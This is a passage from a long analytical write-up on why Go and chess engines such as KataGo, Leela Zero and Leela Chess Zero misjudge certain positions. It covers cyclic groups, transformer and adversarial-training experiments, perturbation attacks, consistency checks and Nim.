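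The broken-ring test shows that closing the ring triggers the error, but not how. Double-counting would produce this pattern, but so would any other rule that worked on ordinary groups and failed on rings. To distinguish them, researchers could give the network a chain and a ring with four liberties each, then add liberties to the chain until the network rated it as safe as the ring. If that took a total of around 8, 16 or 24 liberties, and the number depended on the ring's length as the formula predicts, the case for running totals would be much stronger.

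Wu was more than 70% confident that convolutional networks and scarce data are the main reason for the error, even if the details of his account are wrong. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he said people were still not entirely sure of the cause. Researchers have since tested the role of convolutional networks by training a transformer instead.

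### The dispute over natural abstractions

Liberties seem a good candidate for a natural abstraction, since Go's rules define them exactly and nobody can play well without them. In the online discussion of Wu's hypothesis, one commenter called KataGo's error "a pretty big strike" against the idea. On this view, a natural abstraction is an attractor, so a learner that gets close should end up with the true concept rather than a slightly corrupted version. KataGo seems to have learned something that matches liberties in nearly all normal games but fails on large rings. Another commenter suggested that natural abstractions exist but are hard to find. The critic replied that if a concept is no easier to find than its corrupted version, calling it natural makes little sense.

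Wu thought that there were two simple concepts for the network to learn. One is the size of the set of empty points next to the group,

$$L(G) = \left|\,\bigcup_{s \in G} E(s)\,\right|$$

where $E(s)$ contains the empty points next to stone $s$. A set contains each point only once, so rings cause no problem. The other concept is the running total, with a correction for points that touch the group on several sides. Wu considers the set more elegant mathematically but the running total easier to compute, because it needs no memory of the points already visited. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a network of connected points and forget to check for loops. Normal games contain very little data that could separate the two concepts, so even a slight inductive bias towards the easier computation could decide which one the network learns.

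Others drew milder conclusions. One agreed that the error weakens the case for natural abstractions, but thought that KataGo had almost learned the right concept and that training for robustness would bring it closer. Another had the opposite intuition from the critic and saw the adversary's discovery as a further round of natural abstraction, this time applied to the gaps in KataGo's understanding. This view has some support, because Pelrine learned the weakness from game records and used it against other engines, which would have been difficult if it were an arbitrary quirk of one network.

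The discussion was mostly about KataGo, but other engines fail on the same kind of position. This is some evidence that similar learners converge, since there would be little sign of convergence if each engine had learned a different wrong idea of a liberty. But it is also evidence against the claim that they converge on the rules' definition of a liberty.

Whether the shared error counts for or against natural abstractions therefore depends on what makes a concept natural. If naturalness depends only on the game, the error is a counterexample. If it also depends on the learner's data and computing resources, the running total may be the natural concept for a convolutional network that rarely encounters rings. The second definition is easier to reconcile with the evidence, but it predicts less, because one has to know a good deal about a learner before saying what it will learn.

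The engines could also be making the same mistake through different internal computations. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, asked whether anyone could find a liberty-counting mechanism that explains the attack. Wu replied by pointing to his hypothesis, which he thinks is more likely than not roughly right. The layer 26 analysis covers only KataGo, so it can't show whether the engines share a wrong concept or only make the same mistake.

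Human players also start with rules that fail on rings. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu describes a common rule of thumb that an eye is false (it doesn't count towards a group's safety) if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. Some rings survive with two eyes that are false by this rule, a shape known as a two-headed dragon. The rule makes these safe rings look dead, which is the opposite of the error the adversary exploits. Wu says people usually understand the exception soon after someone explains it, whereas a neural network seems to need many examples.

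## Tests of what causes the cyclic-group weakness

Wu suspects that the cyclic-group error comes from convolutional networks combined with training games that rarely contain a large ring. Self-play may also contribute, because an engine that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent who attacks a ring that the engine wrongly considers safe. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) changed the network in one experiment and studied changes to the training games in two others. They trained new adversaries each time and found that the error remained, but the details of the results help to separate the causes.

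A win rate alone can be hard to interpret in these experiments. Game theorists measure an engine's weakness by its exploitability, the gap between its result against the worst possible opponent and the result of perfect play. If a win scores +1, a loss scores −1 and each side plays both colours equally often, perfect play averages at least 0. An adversary that wins a share $w$ of the games therefore proves an exploitability of at least

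$$0 - \big[(1 - w) - w\big] = 2w - 1$$

At 78% this is 0.56. At 42% it is negative, which is not evidence of a weakness by this measure, since a perfect player would also win at least half the games. Tseng and colleagues also use a more practical standard. They call an engine human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could never take over during one of its games and consistently do much better. An amateur can save a threatened ring by capturing the weak group inside it, so an engine that keeps losing rings fails this standard even if it wins most of its games.

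### A transformer trained on its own games

To test whether architecture causes the weakness, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a type of network first developed for images. Like Leela Chess Zero's transformer, it lets information pass directly between distant parts of the board, which it divides into patches of two points by two.

The transformer was trained only on games played by transformers. It grew from 4 layers to 8 and then 16, and each larger network first trained on the smaller one's games. Training took 563 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), about 2.6% of the computation used to train the KataGo network in the original attack. The finished engine needed a lot of search to play well, but at 32,768 visits per move it was roughly as strong as the best human professionals. At 65,536 visits it won two of three games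 against professionals.

The original adversary, which had not trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this engine at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, this time against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the engine at 65,536 visits using the cyclic attack, according to the project's page *Vision transformer*.

The transformer's vulnerability is enough to show that this error is not limited to convolutional networks, but convolution could still make it more likely or more severe. Tseng and colleagues' conclusion that convolutional architectures are not the cause is therefore too strong. As a control, they trained a ten-block convolutional network by a similar recipe, and it became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. They take this as a sign that transformers may be marginally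 more robust at equal strength, which would be consistent with convolution contributing to the error.

The two networks otherwise behaved alike. Both became vulnerable early in training, and neither showed any sign of becoming less vulnerable as it grew stronger. The adversary trained against the transformer was also very effective against the convolutional control, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers.

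One objection is that the transformer's 16 layers may be too few to follow a large ring around the board. Tseng and colleagues reply that, if so, it should do better on small boards, where rings are shorter. It still lost to the adversary on 13×13 boards, and at 512 visits it misjudged a ring set up by hand on an 11×11 board. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would solve the problem.

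A transformer could also make its own version of the error that Wu proposed, in which a network counts the same liberties or eyes again as information travels around a ring. Suppose each stone adds the total held by a stone further along the group to its own, and the distance doubles with every layer:

$$T_i(t+1) = T_i(t) + T_{i+2^t}(t)$$

After $t$ layers, each total covers $2^t$ stones. In a chain, the total at the first stone stops at the right number. In the earlier example of a 12-stone ring with four liberties, the total at stone 0 keeps growing, from 5 after four layers to 10 after five and 21 after six. This is only an illustration, and a search found no study that tests for such a mechanism in the transformer. But it means that direct access to the whole board doesn't by itself make a network count correctly.

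The transformer also kept KataGo's inputs, its outputs and most of its self-play training method. If the error comes from any of these, changing the layers between input and output would not have removed it. The main difference in training was that the transformer did not use KataGo's hand-picked starting positions, so it got no extra training on rings.

### A mixed network trained on human games

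Training two networks on the same data is a cleaner test of architecture. Ju and colleagues did this in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (IJCAI 2025), using a million games between strong human players. Both networks have ten blocks. One uses only convolutional blocks, while the other, called ResTNet, has three transformer blocks with convolutional blocks before and between them.

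The first test used 24 games in which the original adversary had set up a ring against KataGo. Each network predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet.

The true answer is always −1 or +1, so a network that always answered 0 would score exactly 1. The convolutional network did much worse than that, so it must have been confidently wrong about many of the rings. ResTNet's 1.07 is no better than always answering 0, but that average could combine confident right answers with confident wrong ones. A network that always answered −1 or +1, and was wrong about a share $f$ of the stones, would score $4f$. On that assumption, ResTNet was wrong about 27% of the stones and the convolutional network about 65%.

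The second test fits that interpretation. Each network took over partway through the same 24 games and played each one out against the adversary 30 times, for 720 games per network. The adversary won 70.4% of its games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against ResTNet. Ju and colleagues don't say how many visits either network used in these games.

Architecture therefore seems to affect how often the error occurs, though a transformer can make it too. Some of the improvement may come from ResTNet being the better player overall. It won 60.9% of its games against four early KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network at the same thinking time. The 720 games also come from only 24 starting positions, which limits their variety. The adversary had trained against KataGo, so the result doesn't show how ResTNet would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

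How a network combines convolutional and transformer blocks also affects its general strength. In 9×9 Go, a six-block pure transformer won 39.9% of its games against KataGo networks, a purely convolutional network won 54.6%, and one that alternated two convolutional blocks with one transformer block won 60.8%. Tseng and colleagues likewise found their pure transformer weaker than a convolutional network that used the same amount of computation. A pure transformer was a reasonable choice for testing whether the error requires convolution, but another architecture may be more likely to avoid the error.

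### Ring positions in KataGo's training

If the error comes from a shortage of rings in normal games, more games with threatened rings should correct it. In December 2022, KataGo's main run began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players reported other kinds of ring, but few games started from such positions even then. KataGo gained about 266 million rows of training data between the last network before the change and the one from May 2023, according to the row counts in their file names. The totals on KataGo's training site give about 51 rows per game, so 0.08% of the games in that period is roughly 4,000.

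After training on the extra games, the May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary, whose attack those games were based on. It did so without any search, according to the project's page *Early adversarial training*. But the adversary started winning again after researchers trained it further against the new network, and the same happened with two later networks.

| KataGo network | Wins by an adversary retrained against it | Adversary's total training cost, relative to the network's |
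|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |

The adversaries in the table trained for different lengths of time and happened to find different attacks, so the results don't show that KataGo was getting worse at defending rings. The adversary in the first row moved the ring from a corner to the middle of one side. The one in the second row almost always built the same shape inside the ring, so Tseng and colleagues suspected that the extra training had left fewer kinds of ring that worked.

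In February 2024, Wu added positions from the second of these attacks and from an unrelated attack that used gifts of stones. By May, the second adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then needed only 293 GPU-days of further training to produce the adversary in the last row, which builds longer and larger rings. It also beat earlier KataGo networks, including the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, so the February positions did not create the weakness to larger rings.

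Wu gives one reason the extra positions might help only gradually. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, he says an early retrained network had improved mostly in positions a few moves before the capture. The correction then has to spread to earlier positions over many generations of networks, much as Tian and colleagues expected ELF OpenGo to learn the endgame before the opening. Until then, an attacker can still win by making the capture inevitable well in advance.

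This explains a delay, but the new attacks also used rings that looked different. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the experiments, Wu lists some of the ways ring positions vary. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none, and any eye may have the unusual shape of a two-headed dragon. Its connections may be loose or solid. The group inside may be dead, alive or unsettled, and the ring may be racing for liberties, making eyes or both. A second ring may sit inside the first, or there may be complications in filling the liberties. Counting only the features with a few possible values gives about 720 combinations, not including differences in the ring's size or the number of liberties each group has. Some of these combinations may never occur, but a few sets of hand-written positions can't cover most of them.

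### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried to cover more kinds of ring automatically. They started from the KataGo network in the original attack, which had no special ring training. They trained the network until it could beat the current adversary, then trained the adversary until it could beat the improved network or had used up its computing budget. They repeated these two steps nine times.

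During the defence step, 18% of the games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. KataGo's share was 0.08%, but the two kinds of game aren't directly comparable, because many moves in a full game have nothing to do with the ring. At 256 visits, the network soon beat each adversary in more than 95% of games. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because their games remained in the training data.

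The last adversary still won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine rounds produced ring attacks, but the details varied. One adversary put a very large group inside the ring, later ones used a small group, and the last used a compact diamond. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but learning to handle one did not reliably help the network with the next.

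Two more adversaries trained against the final network but none of the intermediate ones. They won 81% and 91% of games when the network used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. One of them tends to begin by passing, and in a sample game on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training* it places its first stone on move 9. The other started from an early adversary that didn't yet use rings, but it still learned a ring attack. So an adversary could easily rediscover the weakness to rings from a different starting point, at least when the network did little search.

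The particular attack that an adversary finds depends more on how its training happens to go. Tseng and colleagues noticed that the adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did badly against the networks they trained against. Yet the ninth adversary beat those networks, even with plenty of search. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck improving the first attack that partly worked. An adversary that started with the weights of the KataGo network it was trying to beat made no progress in 50 million training steps. These runs differed in starting point, schedule and length, so they can't show how much the attack depends on the random seed alone.

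The defence may have kept failing because each round supplied only one main kind of ring, so the network saw too few kinds. Or networks like KataGo's may tend to learn each kind separately, in which case more examples would help only if they covered nearly every kind.

This is difficult to settle by running more rounds because finding attacks takes so much compute. The nine attack steps took 5,114 GPU-days, an average of 568 each and 18 times as much in total as the defence steps. If each of the 720 combinations from Wu's list needed its own round, the attacks alone would take about 409,000 GPU-days, nearly ten times as much as training the May 2024 KataGo network. A defence of this kind is practical only if the network can generalise from one ring to many others.

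The extra training also made the engine slightly worse at ordinary Go. The network from before the nine rounds won 66% of games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues therefore probably could not have increased the share of ring games without losing more strength, although a different way of mixing the games might avoid the loss.

### Self-play as the remaining suspect

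Tseng and colleagues reject convolution as the cause and consider self-play a likely one. In self-play, an engine always faces an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses. If both sides evaluate a surrounded ring as safe, the attacker plays elsewhere instead of filling its liberties. The ring then survives, and the result of the game appears to confirm the evaluation.

The number of games that could correct the mistake is roughly

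$$N \times r \times a$$

where $N$ is the total number of games, $r$ is the share that contain a vulnerable ring, and $a$ is the chance that the opponent attacks it properly despite believing the attack to be pointless. If $r$ is 0.1%, which is Wu's upper estimate for large rings that aren't otherwise safe, and $a$ is one in a thousand, only one game in a million teaches the right lesson. The value of $a$ is a guess, but it shows how self-play could make a rare position even rarer in the training data.

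The human-game experiment suggests that too few examples of rings can produce the error even without self-play. Ju and colleagues trained their convolutional network on human games rather than its own. The people in those games could recognise a threatened ring, so $a$ should be much higher than in self-play, yet the network was still confidently wrong about most of the adversary's rings. However, Ju and colleagues trained only one such network and weren't testing this question.

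Something similar happened when Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer. They started each larger network from random weights and trained it on the smaller network's games. The vulnerability to rings returned during this stage, before the new network had played any games of its own. This shows that a new network can pick up the error from a fixed set of games, though self-play may still be a cause because it produced those games.

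In the nine-round experiment, the network no longer played only against itself. It faced nine different adversaries in turn and learned to beat each one but remained vulnerable to the next. If a lack of varied opponents causes the weakness, nine were too few or too similar.

Tseng and colleagues mention a broader alternative, that the weakness comes from deep learning in general. Image classifiers and large language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them, and most of them don't learn through self-play. On this view, a neural network learns whatever rule works on its training examples, and an attacker looks for cases where that rule fails. This explanation fits all of the ring results, but it's too general to predict which error a network will make. Unlike Wu's account, it doesn't explain why Go engines fail on rings in particular.

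Researchers could separate the explanations directly by training networks without self-play. They could generate many ring positions, work out the correct result of each by deep search or by hand, and train networks on all but one variety of ring. If the networks then handled the missing variety, the main problem would be that self-play supplies too few examples. If they failed on it despite training on many other rings, the problem would lie in how the networks generalise. No published experiment of this kind was found.

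The remedies that Tseng and colleagues propose for self-play are also untested against ring attacks. One is to train against a population of opponents, as in policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The program keeps a collection of strategies and finds a mixture of them against which no strategy in the collection has an advantage. It then trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, adds it to the collection and repeats. A new strategy could discover the ring attack, and later ones would have to withstand it.

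Another option is to train directly for an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. DeepMind used such a method to train DeepNash to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. A perfect equilibrium strategy would never lose a won game because of a ring. But any real program would have to approximate one with a neural network, and the approximation could fail on the same rare positions. The population method has a similar limit, because it can only correct weaknesses that one of its strategies has found. Both methods might still do better than ordinary self-play if they produce a wider range of rings.

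Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the engine keep learning while someone tries to exploit it. This fits their finding that defending against a known attack took few resources. It would not fix the underlying error, but an attacker might have to keep finding new versions of the attack.

### KataGo's transformer networks of 2026

KataGo has since moved away from purely convolutional networks. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was its first official release to support transformers. The public training run received its first transformer networks on 25 August, and the project announced that self-play would soon switch to them. KataGo's training site now lists a transformer as the strongest network with a reliable rating. In September the project said that training issues were probably still limiting the new networks.

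The KataGo project describes its transformers as stronger and more efficient than all of its earlier networks, whereas the 2024 transformer was weaker than a convolutional network given the same amount of computation. The 2024 experiment therefore didn't test the best transformers can do in Go. AI Sensei, a commercial service for analysing games, has adopted KataGo's strongest transformer and reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. This is a vendor's claim about general play and doesn't mention rings.

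A search found no published test of the 2026 networks on cyclic positions, and no adversary trained against them. Even if the networks handled these positions well, it would be hard to credit the architecture, because the public training run has included such positions since 2022. The first transformers also presumably learned from games played by earlier convolutional networks, since they were introduced before self-play switched to them.

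For a better comparison, researchers could train a convolutional network and a transformer on KataGo's stored games, once with the games that began from ring positions and once without them. They could then test all four networks on Wu's pairs of complete and broken rings, and train a new adversary against each network. If the transformer misjudged far fewer rings than the convolutional network even without the ring-position games, architecture would explain more of the weakness than the 2024 experiment suggested. If both networks improved only when those games were included, the shortage of rings in ordinary play would be the better explanation.

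## Other weaknesses, shared and unshared

Researchers have found many other weaknesses in Go and chess engines, but most have turned up in fewer engines than the cyclic-group error has. Two engines that misjudge the same position have converged on an error, but they may have little in common if they only misjudge different positions of a similar type.

### Ladders and the flying dagger

A ladder is a forced chase across the board. The attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender adds a stone to gain a second, and the attacker fills one of the two. The group grows in a zigzag until it reaches the edge, where it runs out of liberties and is captured. But if one of the defender's stones lies in its path, the group connects to that stone and escapes.

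*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders, which beginners learn early. Yet its prototype won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Silver and colleagues also noted that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in training.

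The length of the chase probably explains much of this. A ladder that starts near one corner can run for about 14 diagonal steps, and each step takes two moves by each side, so the result is 56 moves away. Suppose that at every move the search gives 90% of its visits to the correct continuation. The share that reaches the end is

$$0.9^{56} \approx 0.27\%$$

or about four visits out of 1,600. Early in training, before the policy treats the moves as forced, practically no visits would get that far. The network then has to judge the ladder without reading it out, and a single stone on the far side of the board can reverse the answer.

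The evidence that self-play engines share a weakness with ladders comes from AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo, which have very similar designs. KataGo can't be used to test whether the weakness is general, because Wu marked ladders in its input, so it never had to learn them unaided.

Go players often say that engines also share a weakness in the flying dagger joseki, a long, complicated corner fight that develops from a 3-3 invasion. The usual remedy for such blind spots is to start some training games from the difficult positions, as KataGo does with hand-picked ones. I found no published test of several engines on the flying dagger, so the claim that they share this weakness is much less certain than the same claim about rings.

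### Boards with irrelevant stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, tested whether adding one or two pointless stones could cause an engine to err. They added the stones to positions from 99 games, inside territory that already belonged to one side, and looked for boards where the engine's judgement changed but the correct judgement did not.

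KataGo with 800 simulations (the same as visits) per move served as the examiner. Let $V$ be the examiner's estimate of the winning probability and $v$ the estimate of the network under attack. A changed board $s'$ counted as a successful attack on the value output if

$$|V(s)-V(s')| \le 0.1, \quad |v(s)-V(s)| \le 0.15, \quad |v(s')-V(s')| \ge 0.5$$

The network therefore had to evaluate the original board roughly correctly but badly misjudge the changed one. Attacks on the policy output had to make the network prefer a move that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 percentage points. The examiner could make the same mistake, so Lan and colleagues also had it evaluate the best move from the original board.

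They tested four networks without search. The first two columns of results give the share of games in which the attack succeeded by adding at most two stones.

| Engine | Value attack | Policy attack | Average boards evaluated in the value attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 92% | 6,152 |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 97% | 37,533 |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 97% | 11,108 |
| CGI | 100% | 96% | 40 |

These figures look worse than they are, because each game offered about 600,000 changed boards on average and an attack counted as a success if the engine failed on just one. Leela Zero's value output was the hardest to fool and CGI's was by far the easiest. Playing strength didn't predict this ranking, since KataGo is much stronger than Leela Zero.

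Search gave some protection, though Lan and colleagues tested this only with KataGo, on 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero. With 25 simulations, the policy attack still succeeded in every game. With 50, the policy attack succeeded in 68% of games and the value attack in 58%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the 68% figure runs from about 43% to 87%. Fifty simulations is also well below the roughly 128 visits at which KataGo probably overtakes the best humans.

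In one example, KataGo could kill a large group of white stones. After two irrelevant stones were added elsewhere, it saved four of its own stones instead. Three amateurs reviewed 100 of the attacks and quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of cases. They could identify all the bad moves that networks chose without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search.

Part of the cause seems to be an input that many of these engines share, the record of recent moves. The added stones become the latest moves, and the networks rely too heavily on the latest move to choose where to play. Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's policy over two orderings of the same moves, which cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one added stone and from 100% to 89% with two.

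All four engines therefore have this type of weakness, but the study searched for each engine's failures separately, so its results don't show whether a board that fools KataGo also fools ELF OpenGo. Running every engine on the boards already found would show this with little extra work. A high overlap would suggest a shared misconception, as with rings, rather than separate gaps in each network's knowledge.

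### Passing, gifts and flaws of a single network

The first successful attack on KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* relied on a scoring rule. Computer Go usually follows the Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone on the board at the end as alive and count an empty area only if it touches stones of just one colour. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. KataGo sometimes passed while the adversary still had dead stones in KataGo's territory. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the empty areas touching those stones did not count for KataGo.

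For example, suppose the adversary plays White and holds a corner of 60 points. KataGo controls the other 301, made up of 45 black stones, six dead white stones and 250 connected empty points. Human scoring would give KataGo 301 points and White 67.5, including komi. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the 250 empty points touch both colours and count for nobody. KataGo gets 45 points, while White gets

$$60 + 6 + 7.5 = 73.5$$

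Lan and colleagues object that KataGo still wins these games by any realistic judgement, which is a fair point against calling its pass a failure at Go as people play it. But KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as an input, so passing was a real mistake under those rules. Either way, the attack reveals much less about the engine's understanding of the board than the capture of a ring does.

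Tseng and colleagues' attack, which gives away stones, won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits per move. They demonstrated it only against that network, and we found no test on another engine that would show whether the flaw is an accident of that network or a common result of self-play.

An attack may not work on an earlier or later network from the same training run. For instance, the cyclic adversary did poorly against a very early KataGo network. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues found a similar pattern in chess in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). They trained their own version of AlphaZero at DeepMind, froze it at different stages, and trained an exploiter against each. The exploiter learned to beat the network from step 50,000 but not those from step 100,000 onwards.

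The later networks may still have had exploitable flaws. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the exploiter never beat them, so it had no wins to learn from. None of these chess networks was very strong, since even with search the engine could not beat Stockfish set above strength level 5.

### The dispute over DeepMind's Go exploit

In Go, the exploiter trained by Timbers and colleagues beat their version of AlphaZero at every amount of search they tried. The engine's policy alone had won every game against two older programs, Pachi and GNU Go. They explain that the exploiter took advantage of how AlphaZero handled end-of-game scoring. The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed. AlphaZero evaluated its position as winning, and human players would have removed the dead stones and given it the win, but the computer's scoring gave the exploiter the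 game.

AlphaZero's policy gave passing a very low probability, so the search hardly examined it until the end of the game. When it did, the network predicted that passing was certain to win. In one case, more search lowered the estimate to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, but passing by then had so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway. Timbers and colleagues guess that the network had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten that they are losing positions.

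A member of the team behind the cyclic attack later argued in an online discussion that the two exploits were distinct, because the final board printed in the early version of the DeepMind paper doesn't look like the result of capturing a large ring. The distinction mattered because the team had cited two distinct exploits, found in different programs, as strong evidence that AlphaZero's approach is inherently vulnerable. A commenter questioned how anyone could tell from such a brief description, and after reading the early version thought the exploit sounded very much like the passing attack on KataGo.

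Timbers and colleagues' explanation of their exploit doesn't involve rings, so the exploit is probably different from the cyclic attack. It seems to depend on the same combination of passing and uncaptured dead stones as the first attack on KataGo. If so, the passing weakness has appeared in two separately trained engines and is less specific to KataGo than it first seemed. One final board, without the moves that led to it, isn't enough to show how closely the two exploits match.

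The commenter also pointed out that an exploiter tends to stop at the first weakness it can exploit. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after they had patched KataGo's passing. DeepMind's exploiter had no incentive to search further, so its result is weak evidence about whether that engine also misjudged rings.

### Inconsistent evaluations in chess

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found a way to detect errors in a chess engine's evaluations without knowing the correct ones. They gave an engine pairs of positions that must have the same value and checked whether its evaluations agreed. If the two evaluations differ widely, at least one must be wrong.

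They tested Leela Chess Zero at 400 visits per position, where it already plays at a superhuman level. The table shows how often its two evaluations differed by more than a given amount, on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
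| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the positions of White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had played it, Leela's estimate fell to 0% because White could then force checkmate.

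The high failure rate for rotated boards is unsurprising. Pawns move in only one direction, so training on normal games does little to teach a chess network that rotating the board sometimes makes no difference. Fluri and colleagues also used artificial test boards, with four matching pieces on each side and no pawns or castling rights. Failures after a recommended or forced move are more relevant to play, because those positions came from real games.

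Eight times as many search visits made failures after recommended moves only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. A genetic algorithm that searched for bad positions by repeatedly altering and recombining the most promising boards found up to nine times more large failures than random sampling.

Fluri and colleagues then ran the same tests on Stockfish 15.1, both with its neural network and with its older hand-made evaluation. They adjusted its search so that each version was about as strong as Leela. Stockfish was usually consistent but failed every type of test at least a few times. Its scores don't mean quite the same thing as Leela's, so the two engines' failure rates aren't directly comparable.

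This is a common symptom, but not yet evidence of a common flaw. Fluri and colleagues reused the same positions for both engines, so someone could check whether they fail on the same ones. Suppose each engine's worst 0.09% of the 200,000 rotated boards were unrelated. The expected number of boards on both lists would be

$$200{,}000 \times 0.0009^2 \approx 0.16$$

Even five shared boards would therefore be far more than expected by chance. The version of Stockfish with handcrafted evaluation would be the better comparison, because it doesn't use a neural network trained on Leela's data.

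Some of Leela's known failures seem to come from its search and would not be expected in Stockfish. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela failed to find the forced checkmate in a famous puzzle after examining 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5% followed a tempting capture and only 7.4% followed the correct first move, a knight check. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish where Leela missed a checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say that a conventional search would typically find the checkmate almost instantly, because such a search doesn't depend on a learned policy to decide which moves to focus on.

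Endgame tablebases, which store the correct result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces, offer a stricter test than consistency checks. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used them to measure human mistakes, and they can measure an engine's mistakes in the same way. Leela can look up tablebase results while it plays, so a fair test would have to turn this off. A useful test would check whether two engines that share no training games choose losing moves in the same positions. No published test of this kind was found, nor any other demonstration that independently trained chess engines share a particular flaw.

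### Nim and the exclusive-or rule

Tablebases cover only positions with few pieces, but in Nim a simple formula gives the correct move in any position. The game starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, which means both players have the same moves available in any position.

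A player finds the winning move by writing each heap in binary and checking whether each column contains an odd or even number of ones, an operation called exclusive-or. Zhou and Riis analyse, for example, a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9.

| Heap | Counters | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
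| D | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A player wants to leave every column even. The opponent's next move must change one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the player can always make them all even again. The empty board is even in every column, so the player who keeps doing this takes the last counter.

In this position, the eights, twos and ones columns are odd. Changing those three digits in heap E turns 9 (1001) into 2 (0010), so taking seven counters from it wins. The same change would make any other heap larger, which the rules don't allow, so this is the only winning move.

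Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The smallest board started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the larger boards added a heap of 11 and then one of 13. Their network was a small LSTM, which reads its input in sequence. The search used 50, 60 or 100 simulations per move, with more on the larger boards.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value output | Accuracy of the policy | Rating against earlier versions |
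|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% | Well above random | Rose quickly |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% | Closer to random | Rose more slowly |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | Almost random | Mostly flat after about 420 rounds |

The value accuracies are difficult to interpret. On the five-heap board, 384 of the 3,840 positions, or 10%, are lost for the player to move. A network that labeled every position a win would be right for 90% of positions on that board and about 94% on the seven-heap board. An accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than guessing only if the test contained about as many lost positions as won ones. The policy results are clearer evidence of failure. At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy rated all moves about equally, and more than four million simulations failed to single out any of the three winning moves.

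The five-heap program shows how narrow an engine's skill can be. In the starting position, its policy gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. The position in the binary table has two fewer counters in one heap, but there the policy gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from heap E, which loses. The search did not correct the error. It appears to have visited the winning move only once in runs of up to 65,536 simulations, and only about nine times in about 4.2 million. If the first visit had returned a high value, the search would have come back to the move, so the network probably misjudged the resulting position too.

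Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position it could reach. A champion can avoid the positions it plays badly, as long as its opponent can't force it into them. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) makes a similar distinction between superhuman and perfect play, using Connect Four and the impartial game Chomp.

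### Why parity is hard to learn

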